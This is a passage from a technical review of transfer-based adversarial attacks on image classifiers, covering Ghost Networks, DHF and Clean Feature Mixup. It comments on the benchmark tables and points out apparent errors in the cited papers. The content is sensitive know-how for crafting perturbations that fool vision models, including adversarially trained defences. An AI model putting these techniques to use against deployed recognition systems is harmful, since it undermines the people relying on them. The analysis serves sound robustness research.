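| Inception-ResNet-v2 | skip connection | 0.08 |

The two scales are not comparable. At Λ = 0.22, each skip connection in ResNet-50 carries between 78% and 122% of its usual signal, but the pattern of activations within it stays intact, whereas dropout destroys parts of the pattern. Even so, the figure for Inception-v3 is strikingly low. Dropping six activations in a thousand at each block reduces the network's accuracy by about a tenth of its original value, which does not suggest that it has many spare activations. The location of the dropout probably matters a good deal. Light masking barely harmed ResNet-101 when Wang, Zhang and colleagues confined it to the late layers, whereas here the errors build up through the whole network.

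Li and colleagues expect deeper networks to be easier to disturb because more random factors multiply. The three ResNets fit this expectation, but Inception-v4, which is deeper than Inception-v3, tolerates twice as much dropout.

The ResNet figures also give a rough check on whether a bigger network tolerates more total disturbance. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have 16, 33 and 50 residual blocks. If the λs are independent, their product has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52 respectively. By this measure, all three networks lose the same accuracy at nearly the same total disturbance, and the extra parameters of ResNet-152 give it no extra tolerance. Inception-ResNet-v2, which uses a different kind of block, reaches the threshold at a lower Λ than any of them.

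### Are the ghosts different enough?

Li and colleagues compared three ghosts of one ResNet-50 with three ResNet-50s that they had trained independently. For each image they measured how far apart two networks' predictions were, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two networks' predicted probabilities over the 1,000 classes and $R = (P+Q)/2$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, R),$$

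where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. The result is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the validation set, the divergence between ghosts was about as large as between the independently trained networks, or larger.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ghosts are less accurate, and two networks that make more random errors will disagree more often even if they have learned the same things. The test also compares predictions on clean images, while the attack uses gradients. Ghosts share all their weights, so they could predict different labels and still respond to much the same changes in the pixels.

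### One ghost, ten ghosts, a hundred ghosts

The transfer experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine networks classify correctly, and the attacks ran for ten steps with ε = 8. Six of the networks were trained normally, and the other three were trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The table shows success rates for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over the other eight networks. The three defended networks lower every average.

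| Surrogate | Gradients per step | Mean success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unaltered | 1 | 29.4 |
| One ghost, the same at every step | 1 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 39.4 |
| 100 ghosts, ten per step | 10 | 50.6 |

The second and third rows use the same network, strength of erosion and amount of computation. The only difference is that the attacker redraws the random numbers at each step, which raises the success rate by 22 percentage points.

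A single perturbed network is 12 points worse than the original as a surrogate. Li and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy. Overfitting may also contribute, because ten steps against one fixed ghost can exploit the quirks of that particular draw, just as I-FGSM does with an ordinary surrogate. In either case, a network that still classifies fairly well under the disturbance is not necessarily a good surrogate, since the fixed ghost does so and its examples transfer badly. The gain comes from changing the disturbance, which fits Li and colleagues' ensemble explanation rather than the rival one, parameter redundancy.

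Averaging ten fixed ghosts at every step worked better than using ten ghosts in turn, but took ten times as much computation. Drawing ten new ghosts at each step improved the result again without adding computation, and this version performed best for all six surrogates. Using one new ghost per step, which takes a tenth of the computation, beat the unaltered network for most surrogates, but not all.

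*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains the gain differently. It argues that both kinds of erosion produce perturbations with smaller interactions, meaning that the effect of one pixel change depends less on the others. Such a perturbation may keep more of its effect in a network that responds to only some of the changes.

### Ghosts against separately trained networks

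If ghosts are a cheap substitute for an ensemble, they should hold up against a real one. Li and colleagues attacked their three independently trained ResNet-50s together and compared the result with an attack on just one of them, using three ghosts per step and 30 in all. Both attacks compute three gradients per step, and the ghosts also save the training of two networks. With MI-FGSM, the 30 ghosts reached 52.5% and the three trained networks 46.8%. (The paper's text gives the difference as 6.70 points, one more than these figures do.)

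These averages cover all nine networks, including the surrogate itself, so they are higher than the ones above. The unaltered ResNet-50 averages 37.2% here instead of 29.4%. If both attacks fool the surrogate nearly every time, excluding it lowers the averages to about 47% for the ghosts and 40% for the trained networks.

Li and colleagues conclude that the number of different networks matters most and that training them independently is less necessary. But that comparison was between 30 ghosts and three trained networks. When one fixed ghost was made from each of the three networks, so that the numbers were equal, the ghosts did worse than the networks they came from. The advantage of ghosts therefore comes from how many the attacker can use. The best result came from combining the two approaches, with a changing series of ghosts from each of the three networks.

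Ghosts also help an attacker who already has several architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of their six ordinary networks and tested on the sixth, with each network serving once as the target. Averaged over the six targets, adding ghosts raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 61.3% to 73.0% and that of MI-FGSM from 73.1% to 82.2%. The gain was largest on Inception-v4, where I-FGSM's success rate rose from 50.9% to 67.8%. These targets are fairly easy. For example, when ResNet-50 is held out, the surrogates still include two larger ResNets. The group's tests on defences from the NeurIPS 2017 competition gave conflicting results, which a later section covers.

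### Tests by other groups

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, with ε = 16, Ghost Networks raise the success rate of MI-FGSM from 57.9% to 77.4% on VGG-16 and from 37.4% to 51.6% on Inception-v3. The gain on the vision transformer ViT is small, from 14.5% to 18.2%. On Swin, another transformer, the success rate falls from 28.1% to 9.9%, which differs so much from the results on the other targets that it may be an error.

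The figures from Wang, Ge and colleagues do not establish their claim that ghosts do worse than other ensembles largely because the members are too alike. According to the caption, every attack in the comparison used four surrogates, including VGG-16, but the plain ensemble fools VGG-16 100% of the time and the ghosts only 77.4%. So the ghosts almost certainly came from ResNet-50 alone, in which case the other methods had the advantage of three more trained networks.

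Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test of diversity in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. They saved nine sets of weights during a single training run of a ResNet-50, using a method that keeps moving the network to new solutions, and attacked one set per step. This is the longitudinal scheme with trained variants in place of random ones. They tried the other methods on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained for the same number of passes through the data. The table gives success rates (%) for MI-FGSM after fifty steps.

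| Surrogate | ResNet-50 (another copy) | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | MNASNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 55.1 | 38.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 16.3 |
| with ghosts | 71.3 | 51.5 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 20.5 |
| with random resizing | 82.5 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 38.6 |
| Nine sets of weights | 82.9 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 56.7 | 36.0 |
| with ghosts | 89.5 | 78.7 | 73.3 | 63.6 | 39.8 |

Ghost Networks raise the transfer rate to every target by a quarter to a third of its original value. The gain falls from 16 percentage points on another ResNet-50 to 4 on EfficientNet-B0. Nine trained variants do much better than random erosion, even though erosion can supply a new variant at each of the fifty steps. This counts against the view that having more variants can largely make up for not training them. Gubri and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, but random resizing,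 which is not theirs, also beats Ghost Networks on all five targets with the same number of gradients per step.

However, erosion can improve an attack that already uses resizing. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, added skip connection erosion to a targeted attack that already used momentum and random resizing, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and 400 steps. Success rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. When they instead averaged ten random resizings at every step, which takes about ten times the computation, success reached only 76.9%, 66.9% and 11.2%. If an attack already varies the image, also varying the network seems to help far more than varying the image further.

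## Diversifying High-level Features: the argument from parameter redundancy

Like Ghost Networks, Diversifying the High-level Features (DHF) randomly changes the surrogate's activations at every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2023. They attribute its gain in transferability to parameter redundancy rather than to an ensemble of varied surrogates.

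They describe DHF as, to their knowledge, the first work to establish a relationship between over-parameterisation and adversarial transfer. That claim is hard to sustain, because *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022) had already used over-parameterisation to justify randomly deleting a surrogate's less important weights during an attack. It appeared in August 2022, eight months before DHF was online. DHF applies the idea to activations and adds an explanation of why redundancy should hinder transfer.

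### From spare parameters to shared features

Networks have become more accurate by growing deeper, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the added layers also bring redundant parameters, especially late in the network. They infer that small changes to late features should have little effect on the classification. They also infer that a network with redundant parameters has many local minima, so the same architecture trained twice ends up with different intermediate features, and two different architectures differ even more. An adversarial example that depends on one network's particular features will then fail on another.

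"Diversifying High-level Features" also assumes that these networks, despite their differences, focus on similar features when they classify. If so, repeatedly varying the surrogate's features should average out those specific to it and leave the shared ones, called invariant features. DHF is supposed to aim the gradient at these.

The last step is the weakest. DHF makes random changes around one trained network, and these differ from the variation between networks that settled into different minima. Gubri and colleagues found that nine trained sets of weights made much better surrogates than random erosion, which suggests that random changes cannot simply replace variation between trained networks. DHF alters activations that every network shares as often as those that only the surrogate has, so any tendency of the attack to favour shared features must come from how the later layers respond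 to the disturbance. The argument does not explain why they would respond in that way.

### Masking activations in ResNet-101

The direct evidence for redundancy is a masking test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues masked a random share ρ of the activations in the last part of ResNet-101 and measured how often the network still classified correctly. They masked only the outputs of convolutional layers inside the residual blocks.

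Masking 10% of the activations in the last 16.7% of the layers (roughly the last five or six of the network's 33 blocks) did not significantly reduce accuracy. Masking half of the activations in the same layers reduced accuracy to 60.0%. Masking more layers or a larger share of activations reduced accuracy further, but it mostly stayed above 50%.

The drop to 60.0% accuracy is large, though they present it as a sign of how much the network can tolerate. An intact ResNet-101 classifies about 77% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so on that set the masked network would make 40 errors per hundred images instead of 23. They do not state which images they used. If they used the 1,000 images from their attack experiments, all of which the intact network classifies correctly, the loss is 40 percentage points. The masked network clearly still recognises a great deal, since random guessing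 among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time. But the claim that the disturbance leaves the classification unaffected fits only the result for light masking, not a surrogate that has lost this much accuracy.

Even that result may be due as much to skip connections as to spare parameters. The masked activations lie on the branch $F$ of each residual block, while the skip connection carries the block's input past them. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) went further and removed whole branches from a trained network, leaving only the skip connections in their place. The network had 110 layers in 54 residual blocks and was trained on CIFAR-10. Removing any single branch made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the size of the feature map, where the effect was modest. With ten branches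 removed, the error rate was still only around 20%. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

Their explanation is that a signal can either pass through or skip each block, so a residual network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ routes from input to output. Removing one branch closes only half of the routes. A VGG network has only one route, so removing a layer breaks it.

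Spare parameters do not obviously explain that contrast. The VGG network, with 128 channels in every layer, had about two million parameters, and a 110-layer residual network of the usual widths has slightly fewer. Veit and colleagues call the residual network's many routes a kind of redundancy, but it comes from the architecture rather than from surplus weights. Removing a layer is far harsher than masking a tenth of its activations, and a VGG network might well survive light masking. Repeating the masking test on a VGG network would show how much of ResNet-101's tolerance depends on its skip connections.

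### Mixing and replacement

DHF can be added to any attack that uses the surrogate's gradient, such as MI-FGSM. At each step, DHF alters the surrogate's feature maps with two operations during the forward pass. The attack then computes the usual loss and gradient through the altered network.

The first operation mixes in the image's own clean features. Let $z_l$ be the feature map of the clean image at layer $l$ and $z_l^{adv}$ that of the current adversarial image. (The paper writes both with a $y$.) DHF replaces the latter with

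$$z_l^{*} = (1-\eta)\, z_l^{adv} + \eta\, z_l, \qquad \eta \sim U(0,\, \eta_{max}),$$

and the main experiments set $\eta_{max} = 0.2$. The clean share is therefore never more than a fifth, and on average a tenth.

DHF then replaces a random 10% of the elements in the mixed feature map with the map's mean.

Suppose a feature map has only four elements, with clean values $z = (1, 2, 0, 1)$ and adversarial values $z^{adv} = (3, 1, 2, 0)$, and that η comes out at 0.2. The mixture is

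$$0.8 \times (3, 1, 2, 0) + 0.2 \times (1, 2, 0, 1) = (2.6,\ 1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.2).$$

Its mean is 1.4. If the random draw selects the third element, the later layers receive $(2.6, 1.2, 1.4, 0.2)$.

Replacing activations with the mean is gentler than dropout, which sets them to zero. The average level of the feature map stays about the same, so DHF does not need to scale up the remaining activations as Ghost Networks does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also point out that replacement with the mean is differentiable and that this gives a more precise gradient. A mask of zeros is differentiable too, however, so the difference must be a matter of degree. Let $g$ be the gradient that arrives from the later layers, $n$ the number of elements in the map and $R$ the set of replaced ones. An element that DHF leaves alone then receives

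$$g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in R} g_j,$$

and a replaced element receives only the sum on the right. Under dropout that sum would be missing. It equals a tenth of the average gradient over the replaced elements. Since positive and negative entries largely cancel in such an average, it will usually be small.

### Mixing leaves a clean image unchanged

Rearranging the mixing formula shows what it does:

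$$z_l^{*} = z_l + (1-\eta)\,\big(z_l^{adv} - z_l\big).$$

The term in brackets is the feature change that the attack has produced so far, and mixing multiplies it by 1 − η. In the example, this shrinks the feature change from $(2, -1, 2, -1)$ to $(1.6, -0.8, 1.6, -0.8)$. Li, Guo and colleagues shrink it in the same way in ILPD, at a single layer and by a fixed factor.

On a clean image, the feature change is zero, so mixing returns $z_l$ exactly for any η and leaves the network's output unchanged. This would hold for any network, even one with no redundant parameters. Mixing therefore cannot provide evidence for Wang, Zhang and colleagues' claim that DHF's transformations are harmless because of redundancy. Of the two operations, only replacement can lower clean accuracy and so needs a surrogate that tolerates disturbance.

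The masking test is only loosely relevant to replacement. It set activations to zero instead of to the mean, which is probably harsher, but its favourable result concerns the last sixth of the layers, whereas the attack replaces 10% of the elements throughout the last five-sixths. The Ghost Networks dropout tests on Inception-v3 showed that even tiny disturbances can add up over many layers, though a ResNet may tolerate them much better because of its skip connections.

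Wang, Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for mixing that does not depend on redundancy. As the attack proceeds, the image becomes adversarial, but the surrogate classifies most of the images around it correctly. They argue that this makes the gradient there unstable, and that mixing in some clean features helps the attack leave such a region. They expect the image's own clean features to disturb recognition less than the unrelated images that Admix uses.

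This reasoning is close to the explanation for ILPD, that a less adversarial feature map gives a gradient more like the target model's. It also implies that mixing matters more as the attack goes on. MI-FGSM starts from the clean image, so the adversarial and clean features are identical at the first step. Mixing them has no effect, and replacement is the only change DHF makes.

### Where the mixing acts in a residual block

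A residual block adds the output of its branch $F$ to its input, so an attacker could mix in clean features either before or after the addition. The formula doesn't specify which DHF does, and only the released code could show this. The choice affects the size of the feature change and how much each route contributes to the gradient.

If DHF mixes after the addition, it shrinks the whole feature change at every block, and the effect compounds from one block to the next. Five-sixths of ResNet-101 is about 27 blocks. If each block draws its own η and responds roughly linearly, the feature change at the end of the network is on average $0.9^{27}$, or about 6%, of what it would otherwise be. That would make DHF's mixing stronger than ILPD's, whose main experiments keep between a tenth and a half of the change. The same factors multiply the gradient on its way back, but they scale every route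 equally and so don't change its direction. As in ILPD, the mixing affects the attack only by changing the point at which the gradient is evaluated.

If DHF mixes before the addition, the skip connection carries the feature change past each block in full and only the branch shrinks it. The gradient that reaches the pixels then has the form

$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1} \left(1 + (1-\eta_i)\, \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{z_L} J,$$

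where 1 stands for the skip connection, $L$ is the number of blocks, and $\eta_i = 0$ for the early blocks that DHF leaves alone. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route through the network. Each time a route passes through an altered branch, its term picks up a factor 1 − η, so DHF reduces the weight of routes that use many branches and leaves the pure skip route at full strength.

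The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) does this deliberately. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Skip Connections Matter* that gradients that return through skip connections transfer better than those that return through the branches. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target, leaving the last two branches out of backpropagation raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. SGM therefore multiplies the gradient by a constant γ whenever it passes through a branch. With γ = 0.5 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, PGD's success rate on Inception-v3 rose from 26.6% to 44.8%.

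For their main experiments on ResNets, Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.2, much lower than anything DHF's mixing could produce. A route through five branches keeps 0.03% of its weight under SGM, compared with about 59% under DHF. Such reweighting could contribute to DHF's gain but is unlikely to explain all of it. SGM is also a useful comparison because it does not change the forward pass. The surrogate classifies every image exactly as before, so SGM's improvement does not depend on the surrogate tolerating any disturbance.

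### Success rates on undefended models

The experiments used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one from each category, that every model in the study classifies correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept the usual MI-FGSM settings, with ε = 16. They made adversarial examples on three surrogates (ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and averaged the results. The nine targets were these three networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet, and the vision transformers ViT and Swin.

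All three surrogates have skip connections, which SGM requires. This allows a like-for-like comparison, but it excludes surrogates such as VGG, so it does not test the claim that DHF suits any architecture, or whether redundancy is enough without skip connections.

The following success rates (%) are for MI-FGSM. "Unaltered" means that the attack uses the surrogate as trained.

| Target | Unaltered | SGM | Ghost Networks | DHF |
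|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 40.5 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 74.7 |
| MobileNet | 52.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 62.9 |
| ViT | 23.0 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Swin | 35.1 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

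On average, DHF beats the unaltered surrogate by 16 percentage points and Ghost Networks by 3.4. On MobileNet, it loses to Ghost Networks and, narrowly, to SGM. Its lead over Ghost Networks is about 7 points on each of the two transformers, but averages only 2.3 over the seven convolutional networks. If disturbing features favours the ones that different models share, one would expect the largest advantage on transformers, since they differ most from the surrogates. But the comparison does not separate the effect of mixing from that of replacement, so it cannot show that redundancy is responsible.

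DHF also performs best when combined with other attacks. The table below gives means over the nine targets. NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM that steps along the accumulated gradient before computing the next one. TIM smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image.

| Attack | Unaltered | SGM | Ghost Networks | DHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
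| MI-FGSM | 45.2 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 61.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 47.7 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| DIM (random resizing) | 53.4 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| TIM | 51.8 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 74.4 |

Ghost Networks does better than DHF in only one of the 36 results across these four attacks and nine targets, the MobileNet result. DHF also adds more to random resizing (21 points) than to plain MI-FGSM (16 points), so varying the image and altering the features seem to complement each other, as they did for Ghost Networks in targeted attacks.

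Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared DHF with attacks that change the loss instead of the surrogate's forward pass. With MI-FGSM, TAP averaged 49.4% and ILA 48.4%, only a few points above the unaltered surrogate, and TAP fell below it on ViT. DHF beat FIA by 7.3 points and NAA by 7.8. The comparison did not include ILPD, which appeared online in the same month as DHF and uses the method most similar to DHF's mixing.

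#### A smaller budget

With MI-FGSM at ε = 8, DHF averaged 37.0%, SGM 29.9% and Ghost Networks 29.7%. DHF's lead over Ghost Networks was about 7.3 points, twice its lead at ε = 16. DHF came first on all nine targets, including MobileNet, where it reached 42.1% and Ghost Networks 34.6%. Its loss on MobileNet at ε = 16 therefore looks more like a quirk of that setting than a general weakness.

When the budget falls from 16 to 8, DHF's success rate drops from 76.7% to 44.0% on ResNet-50 but, oddly, only from 47.9% to 43.3% on ResNet-101. At ε = 16, every method scores within about three points of the unaltered surrogate on ResNet-101, whereas three of them gain about 20 points on the very similar ResNet-50. Either these ResNet-101 figures contain an error or Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged them differently. Leaving ResNet-101 out would raise DHF's lead over Ghost Networks at ε = 16 from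 3.4 to 3.8 points, so the ranking doesn't depend on it. The tables don't show how much the results vary between random draws, so differences of a few points on single targets deserve some caution.

#### A later comparison

Wang, Ge and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DHF, retested it with MI-FGSM, ε = 16 and a single surrogate, ResNet-50. DHF again beat plain MI-FGSM, by 16.5 points on VGG-16 and 10.8 on ViT. But on convolutional targets it had no advantage over Ghost Networks, which did better on VGG-16 (77.4% against 74.4%), slightly better on MobileNet-v2 (70.6% against 70.1%) and about the same on Inception-v3 (51.6% against 51.8%). DHF was clearly ahead only on transformers, for instance 25.3% against 18.2% on ViT and 40.8% against 29.3% on PiT. The original experiments showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Both groups also attacked defended models, where the gap between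 DHF and Ghost Networks is much larger; a later section covers those results.

### Which operation does the work

Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied DHF's three settings one at a time and measured the average success rate on the target models.

To test the effect of the clean share, they kept replacement at 10% and raised $\eta_{max}$ from 0 to 0.5. At zero, where DHF consists of replacement alone, the examples transferred poorly. Success rose steadily until $\eta_{max}$ reached about 0.2, then declined. They attribute the decline to the growing share of clean features, which makes it hard to compute an accurate gradient.

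To test replacement, they kept $\eta_{max}$ at 0.2 and raised ρ from 0 to 0.5. At ρ = 0, DHF only mixes features, and it already works nearly as well as the full method. Raising ρ to 0.1 improved success slightly, but larger values reduced it significantly. They attribute the drop to the loss of clean accuracy seen in the masking test.

These results fit poorly with the argument from redundancy. Most of DHF's gain comes from mixing, which cannot harm the classification of a clean image on any network. Replacement, the operation for which redundancy matters, adds only a little and starts to do harm once it affects much more than a tenth of the elements. Redundancy may explain why the surrogate can tolerate replacement of that tenth, and the small improvement may come from the variety that replacement introduces, as with Ghost Networks. But redundancy can hardly explain the larger gain from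 mixing. The gradient-alignment account of ILPD fits that gain better and does not depend on spare parameters.

ILPD works best when the clean features make up at least half of the mixture. The best value of $\eta_{max}$ can be reconciled with this result if DHF's mixing accumulates from block to block, because many small reductions then amount to a large one.

#### How high is "high-level"?

The third setting is the share of layers that DHF alters, counted back from the output. Altering the last 16% improved transfer significantly. Transfer success kept rising as DHF altered more layers, peaked at the last 83%, and fell when it altered all of them.

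DHF uses "high-level" broadly, to cover the last five-sixths of the network. In ResNet-101, whose blocks come in groups of 3, 4, 23 and 3, this leaves out only the first group and about half of the second. DHF begins earlier than ILPD's division of ResNet-50, which comes after the second group. Ghost Networks alters every block, so DHF and Ghost Networks differ much less in where they act than their descriptions suggest. In its theoretical part, the DHF paper uses a lemma about the curvature of the loss to argue that late layers are less sensitive, but concludes that one should tend *not* to change the features of the latter layers. This contradicts the method and is presumably a slip.

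The peak at five-sixths also does not show that late features are the right ones to alter. Each additional layer brings DHF closer to the input but also adds another round of mixing and replacement, so success could rise because the total disturbance is stronger rather than because of where it occurs. Success drops when DHF includes the first sixth of the layers, which is the only evidence for sparing early layers, but the extra disturbance could also explain that drop. Separating the two effects would require altering equal numbers of early and late layers while holding the total strength constant.

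The choice of settings also makes DHF look slightly more effective than it would be in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose all three values by their success on the same target models used in the main results, but a real attacker would have to choose them without access to the target.

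## Clean Feature Mixup: mixing in features from other images

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) mostly mixes in features from other images, which disturbs the surrogate even when the image is clean. CFM therefore depends on the surrogate's tolerance in a way that DHF's mixing does not, because DHF mixes in the image's own clean features, which has no effect on a clean image. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) designed CFM for targeted attacks. In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, they argue that a targeted example may concentrate on a few features that the attack found early, in which case it fails on any target model that is insensitive to them.

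### Storing, shuffling and mixing

CFM works on a batch of images, 20 in the main experiments. The attacker attaches a small module to each convolutional and fully connected layer beyond a certain depth, then passes the clean images through the surrogate once. Each module stores its layer's feature maps.

At every step of the attack, each module switches on with probability $p = 0.1$. An active module shuffles the stored feature maps across the batch and mixes one into each image's current feature map:

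$$z_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot z_i + \alpha_i \odot z^{c}_{s_i}, \qquad \alpha_i \sim U(0,\, \alpha_{max}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the current feature map of image $i$, and $z^c_{s_i}$ is the stored map of the clean image that the shuffle paired with it. The ratio $\alpha_i$ has a separate random value for each channel (each grid in the stack). With $\alpha_{max} = 0.75$, one grid may keep nearly all its own values while the next takes almost three-quarters from the other image. In a ResNet-50, roughly four or five layers mix at each step.

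Byun and colleagues do not mix features in the shallow layers because the feature maps there are large and vary a good deal when the attack resizes the image. A map stored from the original image would line up badly with the current one, and mixing the two could disturb the surrogate too much. They attach CFM modules only where the feature map is at most a sixteenth of the size of the image, usually after two pooling layers. These reduce each side to a quarter, so the sixteenth presumably refers to area. If so, the rule excludes little more than the first group of blocks in a ResNet-50, and CFM covers most of the network, as DHF does.

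### The competition account

CFM is based on the idea that an attack will transfer better if it has to succeed against competing perturbations. Byun and colleagues imagine two kinds, one that pulls the image back towards its true class and one that pulls it towards some other wrong class. If the attack relies on only a few features, a competing perturbation can cancel them out. To succeed, the attack has to use more varied features, which makes it more likely that some of them matter to the target model.

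CFM uses stored clean features instead of computing competing attacks, which would require extra backward passes. An image's own clean features weaken the attack's effect and pull the prediction back to the true class. Another image's features pull the prediction towards that image's class, much as an attack with a different target would.

Rewriting the formula separates the two effects. If $z_i^c$ is the clean feature map of image $i$ itself, then

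$$z_i' = z_i^c + (1-\alpha_i)\odot(z_i - z_i^c) + \alpha_i\odot(z^c_{s_i} - z_i^c).$$

The term with $(1-\alpha_i)$ is the feature change that the attack has produced so far, scaled down as in ILPD and DHF. This reduction occurs whichever image supplies the mixed-in features. The term with $z^c_{s_i}$ moves the features towards those of the other image, and is zero if the shuffle returns the image's own features.

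In a batch of 20, a random shuffle gives an image its own features only one time in twenty. The exact frequency seems unimportant. When Byun and colleagues varied the batch size from 5 to 30 images, which changed the frequency from one in five to one in thirty, the average success rate stayed between 61.0% and 61.9%.

They did not measure whether CFM's examples use more varied features, so their only evidence for this explanation is success rates. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) later provided some indirect support in *RaPA*, where they found that CFM's examples rely less on a small set of the surrogate's weights than examples from most other attacks do.

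### Results on ordinary models

The main experiments used the ImageNet-Compatible dataset, 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, each with an assigned target label. The attacks ran for 300 steps with ε = 16 and maximised the target label's raw score instead of minimising cross-entropy. All used momentum and TIM's gradient smoothing. The common baseline, Resized Diverse Inputs (RDI), randomly resizes the image and then returns it to its original size at every step.

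The table gives targeted success rates (%) averaged over ten convolutional networks. One of the ten is always the surrogate, which every attack fools more than 95% of the time, so the table also gives averages without it. Object-based Diverse Input (ODI) draws the image on a random 3D object before computing each gradient. The times are for ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50, all ten | ResNet-50, without surrogate | Inception-v3, all ten | Inception-v3, without surrogate | Seconds per image |
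|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | 49.4 | 44.0 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 3.29 |
| RDI with Admix | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 9.73 |
| RDI with scaled copies | 62.8 | 58.8 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 16.16 |
| ODI | 69.2 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 9.05 |
| RDI with CFM | 74.6 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.9 | 3.72 |

When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, about 10 of the baseline's 14.2 points come from fooling Inception-v3 itself. Leaving it out therefore makes the relative improvement look much larger, with CFM raising success on the other nine networks almost sevenfold.

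CFM also adds little computation. It needs no extra backward passes and only one extra forward pass, to store the features. Byun and colleagues compensated for that pass by running 299 steps instead of 300. With CFM, an attack takes 13% longer than with RDI alone, whereas Admix and ODI take nearly three times as long and scaled copies take about five times as long.

Vision transformers remain hard to fool. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding CFM to RDI raises the average success rate on five transformers from 5.7% to 21.8%, but the rate on ViT is only 4.3%, and ODI does better than CFM on three of the five. Changing the surrogate helps more than adding CFM. With a ResNet-50 trained on slightly perturbed images, RDI alone averages 29.1% on the same transformers, and adding CFM raises this to 50.7%.

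On CIFAR-10, CFM's results depend heavily on the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM fools each of five ordinary single networks at least 97% of the time. When the surrogate is Inception-v3, one of those five, CFM's success rates on the other four range from 29% to 57%. With this surrogate, variance tuning does better on all four, but it uses gradients from points near the current image and takes about five times as long.

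### How much the other images contribute

Byun and colleagues switched off parts of CFM in turn to find out which ones matter. They used the perturbation-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested on ten harder targets (five convolutional networks and the five transformers). The table gives average success rates (%).

| Features mixed in | Separate ratio per channel | One ratio for the whole map |
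|---|---|---|
| Clean features, shuffled across the batch | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| The image's own clean features | 55.7 | 56.3 |
| Current features of the images under attack, shuffled | 59.2 | 59.1 |

The separate ratios make almost no difference. Shuffling adds about six points. The baseline without any mixing reaches 41.0% on these targets, and mixing in an image's own clean features provides 14.7 of the 20.9 points that the full method gains. Most of CFM's benefit therefore comes from weakening the attack's feature change, and gradient alignment could explain that part as well as it explains ILPD. Other images may contribute even less than six points, because Byun and colleagues chose $p$ and $\alpha_{max}$ for the shuffled version. An image's own features disturb the surrogate less and might work better in larger amounts, as they do in ILPD.

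The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the competition account. The current features of another image in the batch contain a targeted attack on a different class, which is almost exactly the rival that the account describes, yet they work slightly worse than clean features. Byun and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the features need to be clean, but do not explain why features that fit the competition account more closely should work less well.

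The paper also compares these results with Admix, which mixes images rather than features, and gives Admix's average as 37.0%. The appendix lists 45.5% for the same surrogate and targets, so the figure in the text is probably a mistake. Mixing an image's own features still beats Admix by ten percentage points, and the full method beats it by sixteen, although Admix computes three gradients per step and CFM only one.

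CFM also relies on random resizing. The attack's average success rate from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the harder targets is 0.6% without CFM or resizing, 9.3% with CFM alone, 17.5% with resizing alone, and 42.8% with both.

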